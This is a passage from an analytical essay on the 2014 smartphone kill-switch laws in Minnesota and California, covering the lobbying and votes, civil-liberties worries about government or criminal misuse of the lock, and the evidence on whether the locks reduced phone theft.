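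CTIA announced its voluntary commitment on 15 April, while bills were pending in Minnesota, California and Congress. Atkins had wanted roughly this result. Associations Now's *CTIA's Voluntary "Kill Switch" Plan Gets Mixed Reviews* (2014) reported that public officials welcomed the promise of free software, but some objected that owners would have to opt in. Asurion, a phone insurer, also signed the commitment, which counts slightly against the theory that insurance income motivated the resistance. But an insurer had less to fear from a tool that many owners would never turn on.

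The pledge made a Minnesota law easy to pass, because the bill required little more than the industry had already offered. Atkins defended passing it anyway as a "belt and suspenders" arrangement. The state Senate approved the bill 44 to 14 in May, the Star Tribune reported, and Governor Mark Dayton signed it soon after.

### How SB 962 failed and then passed

In California the pledge seems to have had the opposite effect. Leno had introduced SB 962 in February, and a Senate committee had approved it by 6 votes to 2 on 1 April. On 24 April, nine days after CTIA's announcement, the bill failed in the full Senate because it received 19 votes to 17 and needed 21 to pass the 40-member chamber. The Senate then agreed by 37 to 0 to let Leno try again, according to LegiScan's *CA SB962* (2014).

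Leno blamed a powerful industry lobby. Gutierrez reported in the San Francisco Chronicle (*Lawmakers reject bill requiring cell phone kill-switch*) that many people also saw the pledge as an attempt to head off legislation. By this stage the practical disagreement was narrow. CTIA accepted that phones should have a kill switch but wanted it off by default, while Leno wanted it on by default.

Six Democrats had voted against the bill, and the Consumer Federation of California, which supported it, published their names. The federation also cited a Los Angeles Times column, which reported that telecom companies had given state senators nearly $1.4 million, about half of it from AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile. Donations on that scale probably helped the companies get senators' attention, but they do not show why any particular senator voted no, and five of the six voted yes two weeks later.

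At least one of the six was thinking about a handset maker as well as the carriers. Jim Beall of San Jose said he had to pay attention to Apple's concerns because Apple was the biggest employer in his district, according to Calefati's *Despite Opposition from the Telecommunications Industry, Cell Phone Protection Bill Will Come Up Again*. CTIA was then lobbying for Apple, Samsung and Microsoft as well as Verizon and AT&T.

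Leno's amendments of 5 May addressed the manufacturers' concerns. He dropped tablets from the bill, delayed its start from January to July 2015 and exempted phones made before then, but he refused to make the switch opt-in. In *State Senate OKs Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Bill on 2nd Try*, an Associated Press report, Thompson writes that Leno said the changes had ended opposition from Apple and Microsoft. Apple offered several further amendments that week. It had a commercial reason to accept the revised bill, because iPhones already had a lock that did most of what the bill required.

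Before the second vote, CTIA sent senators a memo with the new argument that an abusive partner might use the switch to disable a victim's phone. Rasmussen, in *Smartphone "kill switch" bill facing unusual opposition* for the television station KTVU, reported that Gascón accused the association of "hiding behind battered women" and replied that calls to 911 would still work. His reply covered only part of the problem, because a victim may also need to call a friend or a shelter, and an abuser who set up the phone or knows the password could lock it. But an abuser could already do this with the locks on sale, and Kathy Black, who ran a San Francisco shelter organisation, saw no evidence that the bill would make the people she worked with more vulnerable than anyone else.

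The memo also led to a dispute about who was lobbying. Staff for Beall and another senator, Ben Hueso, told Rasmussen that representatives of WEAVE, a Sacramento charity for victims of domestic violence, had visited them about the bill. Hueso's staff said the charity's director, Beth Hassett, had come in person. Hassett denied contacting any legislators and said WEAVE had no position. Verizon had given the charity $24,500 in 2010 and 2011, and an AT&T employee sat on its board, though AT&T said she did so as a private citizen. Those links don't establish that either carrier arranged the visits.

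The Senate passed the amended bill on 8 May by 26 votes to 8. Every Democrat who voted supported it, as did two Republicans. Some senators still worried that shops would pay fines for phones they had neither designed nor programmed, and Leno agreed to consider changes. The Assembly added protections for retailers, an exemption for some older models and a ban on local rules, then passed the bill on 7 August by 53 votes to 20. The Senate accepted the changes four days later by 28 to 8.

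### Who was for and against the bill

The opposition shrank between June and August, according to official lists of supporters and opponents kept by the legislature's staff. The Assembly committee published one list for its hearing on 17 June, and the Senate Rules Committee published another that was current on 7 August.

| Group | List for 17 June 2014 | List for 7 August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Police bodies and prosecutors | Support | Support |
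| Individual cities, including Los Angeles, Oakland and San Diego | Support | Support |
| League of California Cities | Support | Oppose |
| Consumer groups, including Consumers Union and Consumer Action | Support | Support |
| Handset makers | Huawei, Motorola and Nokia oppose | None listed |
| Carriers | Sprint and T-Mobile oppose | None listed |
| CTIA | Oppose | Oppose |
| California Retailers Association | Oppose | Not listed |
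| State, Los Angeles and San Jose chambers of commerce | Oppose | Oppose |
| Technology trade groups, including TechNet and TechAmerica | Oppose | Oppose |
| EFF | Not listed | Oppose |

Supporters also included London's Metropolitan Police, the California Pawnbrokers Association and transit agencies, whose passengers were frequent victims. The Oakland Chamber of Commerce broke with the other business chambers and supported the bill. The digital rights group EFF opposed the bill mainly because it distrusts laws that prescribe a particular technology.

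Some changes in the lists closely match the amendments. The California Retailers Association was no longer listed as an opponent after the Assembly added protections for shops. The League of California Cities joined the opposition, most likely because the bill now barred cities from passing their own rules. San Francisco supervisor London Breed had proposed such a local law two days before the Senate's May vote.

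The carriers' retreat is harder to explain. AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile had all joined CTIA's letter against the bill (Djuhana, 2015, *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect*). AT&T and Verizon were absent from the June list of opponents, and Sprint and T-Mobile had dropped off by August. Leno's office announced that AT&T and Verizon had withdrawn their opposition, along with Apple, BlackBerry, Google, Microsoft and Samsung (Heaton, *California Close to Mandating Smartphone Kill Switches*). By then all four carriers had signed CTIA's pledge, and the bill left other companies to supply the lock. The carriers had little to gain by continuing to fight, and doing so would have reminded people of the Samsung emails.

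CTIA itself never dropped its opposition. After the Assembly vote, Hastings called the bill unnecessary and repeated that state-by-state mandates harmed consumers. Gascón's spokesman, Max Szabo, said that the makers of 97 percent of smartphones sold in the country had dropped their opposition, and asked whether "these insurance giants are hiding behind this lobbying group", in a remark that the Consumer Federation of California reprinted. Carriers could have stopped opposing the bill publicly while still funding CTIA's opposition. But CTIA, as a national trade association, also had its own reason to oppose the first strict state mandate, since other states might copy it.

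The law took away the power carriers had used against Samsung. From July 2015, a carrier's own shops in California counted as retailers, so a carrier that insisted on phones without a lock and knowingly sold them would be breaking the law.

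## Could governments or hackers turn the switch against owners?

Civil liberties groups worried less about the carriers than about who else might gain control of the lock. In a letter to the Assembly committee on 16 June 2014, the day before its hearing on SB 962, the digital rights group EFF (2014) accepted that anti-theft tools could help reduce theft but opposed a law requiring them.

EFF's first objection was that a mandate could "lock in" inferior technology. Owners could already choose from more than 30 anti-theft apps, from companies such as Lookout, Prey and Avast, and there were far fewer phone makers than apps. If every maker had to build in its own tool, independent developers might find it hard to compete. This seems the weaker of EFF's objections. The California Code lets makers use any hardware or software that meets its requirements, and lets anyone offer extra tools. A factory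 reset also erases ordinary apps, so most independent developers couldn't have met the law's main requirement without a phone maker's help.

California already had a legal procedure for officials who wanted to cut off communications, and EFF objected that SB 962 would give them a technical means of doing so on every new smartphone. In a post published the same week, EFF called this objection "more grave" than its other one. In its letter, EFF called the required lock a "backdoor" and argued that it was difficult to build a kill switch that only the owner could use.

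The two objections partly conflict, because if good tools already existed, so did much of the danger. Apple, for example, had put Activation Lock on iPhones without any law. But the bill could still add to the danger, because it would extend such locks to phones that lacked them and prompt every buyer to turn them on.

### The BART shutdown of 2011

EFF's fear came from an incident on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. On 3 July 2011, a BART police officer shot and killed Charles Hill at Civic Center station. Eight days later, protesters there blocked train doors, and one climbed on top of a train. BART told customers in a letter that the protest had disrupted 96 trains, about two thirds of those running at rush hour.

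BART's police then learned of another protest planned for 11 August. They believed the organisers would give instructions by phone once people reached the platforms, and that protesters would text each other the locations of police officers. BART cut mobile service in parts of its system from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. that day. Passengers on the affected platforms could not call anyone by mobile phone, including 911. BART pointed out that phones still worked at street level, that it had sent more than 120 extra officers and staff, and that nobody had reported a passenger emergency during the cut.

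BART could cut mobile service on its own because it controlled the equipment that connected underground passengers to their carriers, as Feld and Siy (2011) explained to the FCC in *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*. BART first claimed to have asked the carriers to cut service, then corrected its statement a few hours later, Computerwoche reported. In *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Ozer (2011) called BART the first known US government agency to block mobile service to disrupt a political protest.

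BART said it had not violated anyone's right to free speech, because it allowed protests only in station areas outside the ticket gates. Feld and Siy's petition, which EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology joined, relied on telecoms law instead. Courts had long refused to let officials disconnect telephones on mere suspicion. In 1942 a California appeal court held that Earl Warren, then the state's attorney general, could not order a phone company to cut off a man suspected of supplying racing information to bookmakers. In a similar case in 1955, Alabama's supreme court ruled against Eugene "Bull" Connor, Birmingham's commissioner of public safety. The petitioners wanted the FCC to confirm that the same principle protected mobile phones.

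BART's board later adopted a policy allowing cell service cuts only when there was strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatened people's safety, according to BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions*. CBS News reported that the board, at the FCC's suggestion, also required the safety benefits of a cut to outweigh its risks.

### Section 7908 and SB 962

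BART's policy applied only to BART, and state legislators wanted a rule for every agency. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed their first bill in 2012 because he wanted police to keep the power to interrupt service when public safety required it, according to the Benton Institute's *California Bill to Restrict Wireless Communication Shutdowns Clears First Hurdle*. He signed a revised version, which took effect in January 2014, Techwire reported. It became section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code.

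The text, which Public.Law reproduces, covered every state and local body in California, including transit districts such as BART. They needed a judge's order before they could interrupt phone service, or have a phone company interrupt it, to protect public safety or prevent illegal use. The judge had to find probable cause that someone was using or would use the service to break the law, and that serious and immediate danger would follow unless the agency acted at once. The judge also had to find that the cut was narrow enough to avoid violating free speech and other rights. The order had to specify which customers or area would lose service, and the cut had to end when the danger ended.

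In an emergency, an agency could act without a court order only if there was an immediate danger of death or great bodily injury and too little time to obtain one. It then had to apply to a court within six hours, or within 24 hours if it explained the delay under penalty of perjury.

BART would have struggled to meet these conditions in 2011. Its police had detailed information about the protest on 10 August, a day before the shutdown, so it probably had time to find a judge. But the exception was still a weakness, because another agency could start and finish a three-hour shutdown like BART's before it had to file anything.

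A single sentence in SB 962 makes any government request to interrupt communications service using the required lock "subject to" section 7908. The Center for Democracy & Technology took this as permission. In an August 2014 article published by Common Dreams, the group warned that police could shut down every phone at a protest by declaring an emergency, without independent approval. It gave the example of Ferguson, Missouri, where police were then ordering protesters and journalists to stop recording them.

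That reading goes further than the text, which limits how agencies may make such requests but does not empower them to disable phones or oblige anyone to obey them. The sentence probably helped owners, because without it an agency could have argued that locking a handset did not interrupt a service and so did not need a judge's approval. EFF read the sentence more carefully, accepting that it was a safeguard but objecting that the technical ability to disable phones would exist whatever later legislators did with that safeguard.

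### What replaced section 7908

Legislators changed the safeguard, mostly in the owner's favour. Section 7908 was due to expire on 1 January 2020. In 2015, the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that recommends legal reforms, proposed removing the expiry date and guaranteeing a chance to challenge a service cut in court, and sought public comment in *Government Interruption of Communication Service*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) then repealed section 7908 before it expired and put similar rules in the Penal Code.

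| | Section 7908 | Penal Code rules that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| What a judge must find | Probable cause, immediate danger and narrow tailoring | The same, and that people would have ample other ways to communicate |
| Who applies | Any state or local body | The body's chief executive or a delegate, under oath |
| Emergency cut without an order | Apply within 6 hours, or 24 with a sworn explanation | The same |
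| Notice to the customer | Not required | Required if the customer is known, except in area-wide cuts |
| Challenge afterwards | No procedure | The customer can ask a court to restore service |
| Cuts that result from a search warrant | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Expiry | 1 January 2020 | None |

The wider list of findings in the California Penal Code's *PEN § 11473* and the right to go to court in *PEN § 11479* were both still in force in January 2026.

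The exemption for search warrants is the most significant loss. The ACLU and EFF fought it while the commission was drafting its proposal, according to Government Technology's *Advocacy Groups Ask State Commission to Modify Law for Restricting Communication Services*. They argued that a judge who issues a search warrant considers the suspect's privacy but not the effect of silencing people, and that Californian agencies obtain a great many warrants. They worried particularly about cell-site simulators, which pose as phone masts and can disrupt nearby calls. The final law kept the exemption.

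The rules also do not bind federal agencies, and they cover only services that connect to the ordinary telephone network and must offer 911. The commission had wanted to protect every type of communication service, but the legislature kept the narrower definition. A locked phone also loses Wi-Fi browsing and messaging apps, which the rules may not cover.

LegalFina's copy of SB 962 still refers to section 7908, which no longer exists. Under California Government Code section 9604, a reference to an old provision carries over to a new one that restates and continues it. A court would probably apply this rule to SB 962, though an agency could argue that the 2017 act changed too much to count as a restatement. The dispute may not matter much, since the Penal Code rules apply to state and local agencies that interrupt phone service, whatever technology they use.

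### Could police use the lock at a protest?

EFF complained that SB 962 was not explicit about who could trigger the lock, and the final text did not fix this. The law restricts who may turn the protection off and who may restore a disabled phone. It requires the lock to work once "initiated," but doesn't specify who may initiate it.

Owners of the phones on sale triggered the lock by logging in to an account with the manufacturer. The command went through the manufacturer's servers, so the manufacturer could presumably send one too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone ‘kill switch’* reprinted a remark by EFF's Parker Higgins that the switch "needs to be in the control of the user". Owners had that control only as long as the manufacturer chose not to act on anyone else's instructions.

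It is unclear whether a Californian court could compel a manufacturer to send the command. The 2017 rules require phone companies to appoint a security employee to help the police carry out a cut. A company that only makes handsets does not provide a phone service, so this duty doesn't obviously apply to it, and SB 962 does not impose such a duty. The rules also protect phone companies from lawsuits when they rely on a court order in good faith. A handset maker might not get that protection, which would give it a reason to refuse. But prosecutors could try a search warrant or some other law, and a manufacturer could also agree to help.

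Even with the manufacturer's help, police would find the lock hard to use against a crowd. It works on one account at a time, so police would have to identify the phones at a protest, perhaps from carriers' records, and match each one to an account. BART did not need to know who was on its platforms. California also requires the lock to be reversible, so protesters, who would still have their phones, should be able to unlock them with a password. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to reject correct passwords, and the lock would then no longer meet California's requirements. Neither EFF nor the Center for Democracy & Technology addressed this point in 2014.

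Some protesters would still be locked out for a while because they had forgotten their passwords or could not connect to the manufacturer's server. A lock may also stop a phone from recording video, which BART's shutdown of cell service did not do, and the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that police would use locks to stop people filming them. But California's law allows a locked phone to call 911, which passengers on BART's platforms could not do.

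A more realistic danger is that officials would use the lock against a few people they could already name, such as a journalist covering a protest or the person organising it. They would not need to identify a crowd, and losing a phone for even an hour during the protest could matter a great deal to either person.

The critics' examples don't show that any government had used a kill switch against phone owners. BART switched off a network, and the police in Ferguson gave orders to people in the street. But misuse could be hard to detect, since an owner whose phone locked without warning would probably suspect a hacker or a fault. California's notice rules would expose some lawful uses, but they don't apply to federal agencies or to service cuts that result from a search warrant.

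### Does the right to opt out help?

California lets owners decline the lock or turn it off later. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection noted that some people might want to opt out because certain anti-theft tools also track a phone's location. EFF thought this right would make little difference in practice because people rarely change default settings.

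EFF was probably right that most owners would leave the lock on, and the bill's supporters were counting on it. The committee's analysis described the bill as requiring "as little action by the consumer as possible". The bill's author and sponsor argued that locks had to be almost universal to undercut the black market. Turning the lock off would protect owners from its misuse, but if most of them did so, it would no longer deter theft.

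An opt-out therefore mainly helps the few people who have a particular reason to worry, and they give up their protection against thieves by using it. It is also of limited use at a protest, because an organiser with a working phone can't reach people whose phones are locked.

Opting out does not remove all of the manufacturer's power either. Even before Activation Lock existed, every new iPhone had to contact Apple before it would run, so Apple could have refused to activate a particular phone. An owner who turns the lock off must still trust Apple not to do so.

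### The "Oleg Pliss" lockouts

Criminals had misused a phone lock before the Assembly committee held its hearing. In late May 2014, iPhone, iPad and Mac owners, most of them in Australia, found their devices locked, with an on-screen message that "Oleg Pliss", most likely a false name, had hacked them. One victim in Melbourne, quoted in eWeek's *Apple iPhones, iPads Hijacked, Held for Ransom in Australia*, was told to send $100 through PayPal to get her devices back.

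The attacker used Apple's own anti-theft service, Find My iPhone, according to Dark Reading's *Apple Users Fend Off Ransom Attacks Against iPhones & Macs* (2014). Anyone who logged in with the owner's password could lock the device and demand money in the message meant for its finder. Stay Smart Online, the Australian government's internet safety service, suspected that hackers had taken over people's Apple accounts and turned on Lost Mode, according to an alert quoted in Technology Decisions' *Apple iCloud users urged to change passwords*.

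Apple said that nobody had broken into iCloud, its online service, and advised customers not to use the same password on several sites. According to International Business Times' *Apple Says iCloud Not Compromised In "Oleg Pliss" iOS Ransom Attack*, the attacker had most likely obtained passwords stolen from another company and tried them on Apple accounts. That would fit Apple's statement but would not by itself explain why nearly all the reports came from Australia, with only a few from Canada, the United States and New Zealand.

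Nobody established how many people lost access to their devices. According to The Jordan Times, an Apple spokeswoman in Sydney said the company had no details of how widespread the attack was. Most of the evidence comes from victims who posted on Apple's support forum, and they may have been a small fraction of those affected.

CTIA had warned that hackers might forge a kill message and disable phones permanently. The attacker in Australia apparently didn't have to forge anything, because Apple's system treated whoever had the password as the owner. Better protection for the account, such as a second check when someone logs in from a new device, would have helped. A stronger lock on the phone would not have, and might have made things worse by leaving victims fewer ways around it. SB 962 sets detailed requirements for the lock but none for the account that controls it.

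The attack also supports the case for a soft kill switch. Victims could recover their devices by proving their identity to Apple or regaining control of their accounts. If the same stolen passwords had controlled a hard kill switch, the attacker could have destroyed them all, although he could not then have held them for ransom.

### Abusive partners

An abusive partner may already know the owner's password. CTIA raised the danger of abuse in its memo to California's senators, while a shelter director doubted that the bill would increase that danger. Neither gave a count of cases.

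The law does little to help a victim in this position. It doesn't define "authorized user", and in practice anyone with the password can act as one. Only an authorized user may turn off the lock, which stops thieves and shop staff from disabling it but could also stop a victim from removing a lock that her partner controls.

Location tracking may be a greater danger than remote locking. The service that lets an owner find a stolen phone also lets anyone with the password track the person carrying it. A victim will notice if her phone locks, but she may not notice that she is being tracked.

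## Did kill switches reduce phone theft?

Phone theft fell in many places after Apple released Activation Lock in September 2013, and the lock probably deserves some of the credit, though it is uncertain how much. Crime in general was falling, police were running operations against phone thieves, and the most widely quoted figures came from officials who had campaigned for kill switches. The state laws can't have directly caused the early falls, because they applied only to phones made from July 2015 onward.

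### The campaign's figures

In February 2015 the three leaders of the S.O.S. Initiative, Schneiderman, Gascón and London's mayor, Boris Johnson, released theft figures for their cities. They reported that iPhone robberies, in which the thief uses or threatens force, fell 25 percent in New York and 40 percent in San Francisco, and that thefts of phones of every make fell 50 percent in London. People often summarise all three figures as falls in iPhone thefts. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*, a news report that follows the announcement closely, gives what each figure measures and the period it covers.

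| City | What police counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Robberies of all mobile phones | January 2013 to December 2014 | −16% |
| New York | Robberies of iPhones | January 2013 to December 2014 | −25% |
| San Francisco | Robberies of all mobile phones | January 2013 to December 2014 | −27% |
| San Francisco | Robberies of iPhones | January 2013 to December 2014 | −40% |
| London | Smartphones stolen from the person without force | Year before October 2013 against the year after | −40% |
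| London | Robberies of smartphones | Year before October 2013 against the year after | −38% |
| London | Monthly average of phones stolen | Since September 2013 | Halved |

London's numbers are the easiest to check because the Mayor of London's *London and New York reaffirm their global crime fighting partnership* (2015) gives the counts. Police recorded 51,530 smartphone thefts and robberies in the year to September 2013 and 31,297 the following year, a fall of 39 percent. The claim that thefts had halved must use a different baseline, probably the months just before the lock came out. The 39 percent figure is more reliable because comparing two full years avoids seasonal effects.

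San Francisco's figures are less impressive given that robberies and thefts of all kinds fell 22 percent there from 2013 to 2014, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. If iPhone robberies had followed that trend, every 100 in 2013 would have become 78 in 2014. The actual number was 60, which is 23 percent lower. Robberies of all phones fell to 73 for every 100 in 2013, only 6 percent below the trend. These gaps are slightly too small because the citywide total includes phone crimes, but they are a better guide to the lock's effect than the 40 and 27 percent drops in the announcement.

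According to the Benton Institute's *Smartphone thefts are dropping; here's why*, police in Chicago and Washington also reported double-digit falls in phone theft in 2014 but did not attribute them to Activation Lock. People in those cities also had iPhones with the lock, so the falls could be due to the lock or to something else.

### Did thieves switch to other phones?

If locks only led thieves to steal other makes of phone, iPhone owners would benefit at other people's expense. New York's figures allow a rough check of whether this happened. Both series count robberies, and the total includes iPhone robberies, so the percentage change for all other phones depends only on *s*, the share of stolen phones that were iPhones at the start. It equals (25*s* − 16) / (1 − *s*). The same method works for San Francisco.

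| Assumed iPhone share of phone robberies in 2013 | Other phones, New York | Other phones, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −7% | −14% |
| 60% | −2.5% | −7.5% |
| 70% | +5% | +3% |
| 80% | +20% | +25% |

In New York, robberies of other phones fell if iPhones made up less than 64 percent of the total, and rose if they made up more. In London, 56 percent of stolen phones were iPhones. If New York's share was the same, robberies of other phones fell by 4 to 5 percent, which gives no sign that thieves switched to them. But a small change in the share changes this result a lot, and New York's share may have been higher.

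Figures for Samsung phones suggested that some thieves had switched to them from iPhones. In June 2014 the S.O.S. Initiative reported a surge in crimes against people whose phones lacked a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Crime data show iPhone "kill switch" curbs thefts*. In San Francisco, iPhone thefts had fallen 38 percent and Samsung thefts had risen 12 percent. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don’t prefer Samsung to Apple*, objected that the initiative's bar charts showed percentages without the underlying counts. Thieves in San Francisco stole far more iPhones than Samsungs, so a 12 percent rise in Samsung thefts meant relatively few extra victims.

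Thieves switching from iPhones to Samsungs offset less than a third of the fall in iPhone thefts. If thieves had originally stolen equal numbers of each make, they would have taken 12 more Samsungs for every 38 iPhones they no longer took. iPhones greatly outnumbered Samsungs among stolen phones, so the true fraction was smaller. Some of the rise in Samsung thefts may also have come from more people owning Samsungs.

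This is roughly what we would expect from research on other crimes. Farrell expected the phone industry to argue that thieves would move on to other targets, and cited a review in which Guerette and Bowers found that most good crime prevention causes little or no displacement of this kind. Crime often also falls among people the measure was not meant to protect. For example, a thief who gives up stealing phones because many are locked also stops stealing unlocked ones.

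### Oakland, Austin and Seattle

In July 2015 the Wall Street Journal published police data from other cities, where Activation Lock seemed to have had much less effect. According to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, iPhone thefts fell 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin, but rose 32 percent in Seattle.

The Oakland and Austin numbers cover the first six months after Activation Lock came out, while Seattle's covers the first year, according to Fierce Network's *Report indicates smartphone 'kill switch' not foolproof*. Austin's also includes lost phones, which a lock would not affect. In Oakland, thefts then picked up again, and the first full year showed a slight increase. By the summer of 2015, monthly thefts were well down in Oakland but back to about their September 2013 level in Austin and Seattle, RCR Wireless News reported.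 September 2013 is not an ideal baseline, though, because Apple released two new iPhones that month and thefts usually rise when a new model comes out.

Gascón suggested that thieves might still risk stealing iPhones because the lock was off by default on older models, and because some buyers wanted locked phones for parts or thought they could unlock them. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply equally to San Francisco, where he credited the lock with a large fall in theft, so they can't explain why Seattle was so different. A Seattle police sergeant blamed owners who were unaware of the risk of carrying an expensive phone at night, but it is hard to see why owners would have suddenly become less aware in 2013.

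The Journal's cities and the three in the S.O.S. announcement are too few to establish the national trend, and neither group may be typical. The leaders of the S.O.S. cities also had a reason to publicise good results. Still, the Journal's figures show that the lock did not reliably cut iPhone theft by a quarter or more wherever people used iPhones.

### Farrell's prediction

Farrell had predicted in the journal *Crime Science* that reversible kill switches would have the same limits as IMEI blocking, and that thieves would learn to get round them too. Kill switches might still reach more phones than IMEI blocking had, because owners could trigger them without relying on a network.

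Farrell made this argument by analogy in a small part of the article, which was finished in 2014 and had no data on thefts after Activation Lock. Some later events support the argument. Many owners left the lock off, and thieves began impersonating owners to get into their phones, according to Fierce Network. James Baldinger, a lawyer who investigated phone fraud for Sprint and other companies, told the Journal that technological fixes "can always be circumvented" and that the only question was the cost.

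The analogy is weaker on how thieves get around each system. Reprogramming a stolen iPhone does not change Apple's record of its owner, so thieves had to get a password or deceive someone, which is slower and harder to do in bulk than changing an IMEI. Farrell was probably right that reversible locks would sometimes be defeated, but the article gives no reason to think they would fail as badly as IMEI blocking.

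### The nearest thing to a controlled study

The best early evidence comes from *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014), which examines police records of phones stolen in London between August 2012 and early January 2014. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, produced the report with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research group that advises governments.

The Behavioural Insights Team used regression discontinuity to compare the trend in thefts just before and just after the launch of iOS 7, the version of Apple's software that introduced Activation Lock. Thefts of iPhones rose slightly at first, then fell faster than the earlier trend would predict. By the end of the period there were between 3 and 15 fewer iPhone thefts a day, a statistically significant difference. The team found no similar pattern for any other phone model, so it attributed the fall to the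 new security features.

That effect is much smaller than the headline figures. People reported almost 100,000 stolen phones to London's police in 2013, and 56 percent were iPhones, or about 150 a day. A reduction of 3 to 15 a day is therefore between 2 and 10 percent. However, the data cover less than four months after the launch, when many owners had not yet turned on the lock and many thieves had not heard of it.

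The comparison with other phones helps to rule out policing as a rival explanation. In February 2013 London's police had begun Operation Ringtone, which sent extra patrols to places where phone theft was common and worked with second-hand dealers to identify stolen handsets. The operation should have reduced thefts of every make. Police intelligence also indicated that the black-market price of some stolen iPhones had fallen, and a lock is supposed to deter thieves by lowering that price.

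The launch of the iPhone 5C and 5S is harder to rule out as an explanation. If a new model causes a temporary rise in thefts, the end of that rise can look like the effect of a lock. Other makes would not show the same rise and fall, so comparing iPhones with them does not separate the two explanations. The study is good evidence that something changed for iPhones in particular, but weaker evidence that Activation Lock was the whole reason.

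### London in 2015

The sequel, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), covered thefts in 2015, after Apple had turned the lock on by default. Thieves took about 800 iPhones a week in London, down from more than 1,000 in 2014. Samsung thefts hardly changed, at 304 a week compared with 318 in 2013, so thieves had evidently not switched from iPhones to Samsungs in large numbers.

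But iPhones' share of stolen phones rose slightly, from 56 to 58.8 percent, which weakens the case that Activation Lock caused most of the fall. London's police recorded about 70,000 phone thefts in 2015. Applying the two shares to the yearly totals implies that iPhone thefts fell by about 26 percent between 2013 and 2015, while thefts of other phones fell by about 34 percent.

Changes in which phones people owned may explain part of this. BlackBerry had been the second most stolen make in the earlier period, and thefts of its phones fell as the brand lost popularity. Some Samsung phones also had locks by 2015. Still, if locks had been the main cause, iPhone thefts should have fallen faster than thefts of other phones, since Apple's lock came first and covered far more phones.

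To account for how many people owned each model, the analysts compared two kinds of theft. A thief who snatches a phone from someone's hand can see which model it is, whereas one who steals a car with a phone inside usually can't. The analysts divided each model's share of the first kind of theft by its share of the second. A high ratio means thieves were seeking out that model.

By this measure, Apple was still the make that thieves targeted most in 2015. The iPhone 6, 6 Plus and 6S were among the five most targeted models, even though Activation Lock had been a default feature since the iPhone 6 launched. The iPhone 4 and 4S, which were less likely to have the lock on, were far down the list. Thieves apparently cared more about how valuable a phone looked than about whether someone could unlock it. But the ratio measures only preferences between models, so it might not have changed even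 if locks had persuaded half of London's thieves to stop stealing phones.

### National estimates

The best-known national figures for the United States come from surveys of phone owners. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimated that thieves stole 2.1 million smartphones in 2014, down 32 percent from 3.1 million in 2013. The magazine warned that a small change in its survey method could account for some of the drop.

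The 2012 estimate also raises doubts. It was 1.6 million, so estimated thefts nearly doubled in 2013, then fell by a third in 2014, when they were still higher than in 2012. Smartphone theft may really have peaked that sharply, since more people were buying smartphones, but some of the change could easily be survey error. Most Android phones also still had no built-in kill switch in 2014, so the lock on iPhones would have had to account for nearly all of the drop.

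The official Crime Survey for England and Wales provides a longer and more consistent series on phone theft. The Behavioural Insights Team reported that the share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7 percent in the 2013/14 survey to 1.2 percent in 2014/15, the largest fall in recent years. There were still 538,000 victims. The team said it was impossible to be certain of the cause, but that better phone security probably played a significant part.

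Phone thefts fell in every category of crime, including burglary and theft from vehicles. Burglars usually want other valuables too, so phone locks give them little reason to stay away. The breadth of the fall therefore suggests that theft in general was also declining, although the fall was largest for pickpocketing, snatching and thefts of unattended belongings, where a lock should matter most.

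### The lock's effect and the laws' effect

England and Wales had no kill-switch law, yet the share of owners who had a phone stolen fell by 29 percent, almost as much as the American estimate. Both falls happened before the Minnesota and California requirements began. In February 2015, officials said thefts were falling in California before its law took effect because some manufacturers had already started installing kill switches, according to NDTV's *Smartphone thefts drop in London and US with anti theft kill switches*.

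As PYMNTS pointed out, the S.O.S. figures largely cover the period before Apple turned the lock on by default in September 2014. The size of the falls in theft is therefore somewhat surprising, because the calculation of a thief's profits showed that phone theft stays quite profitable when only half of owners use the lock. Either thieves thought that more iPhones were locked than really were, or policing and the general decline in crime caused much of the drop.

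In 2017 Gascón's office credited California's "hard-fought legislation" with a 50 percent fall in robberies involving smartphones in San Francisco from their 2013 peak, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?*. But phone robberies in the city had already fallen 27 percent by the end of 2014, six months before the law applied to any phone. More than half of the decline therefore came too early for the law to have caused it directly.

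The law may have caused part of the remaining decline. If robberies went from 100 in 2013 to 73 in 2014 and 50 by the time of the announcement, they fell another 32 percent after 2014. Android phones with locks were spreading in those years, partly because of the state laws, but so were iPhones with the lock on by default, a setting Apple had introduced without being legally required to. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates the improvement, since an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one even without any intervention.

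The laws may also have had an effect before they came into force. A reader of Elmer-DeWitt observed that Google and Microsoft promised kill switches in their next operating systems only after Minnesota passed its law. Manufacturers that expected a mandate had a good reason to start work early. This could explain why Android owners got a lock sooner than they otherwise would have, but not why iPhone robberies fell in late 2013 and 2014.

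### A study that could settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of either state's law or of the effect of kill switches on American phone theft. A good study of the technology would be feasible. Researchers would need police records of each stolen phone, with its model and how the thief took it, from many cities over several years. They would also need manufacturers' figures on how many phones of each model were in use and what share had the lock on. The economist Gonzalez-Navarro obtained similar data for a study of car theft from the carmaker Ford and from Lojack, which makes trackers for stolen cars.

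Phone makers introduced locks at different times. Apple released its lock in 2013 and turned it on by default in 2014, Samsung added one to a few models at a time, and many other Android makers followed in 2015. Researchers could therefore check whether thefts of each model fell soon after it got a lock, compared with models that did not yet have one. Apple's change of default would be an especially useful test because it increased the number of locked phones. If locks deter theft, iPhone thefts should have fallen further as owners installed the new software.

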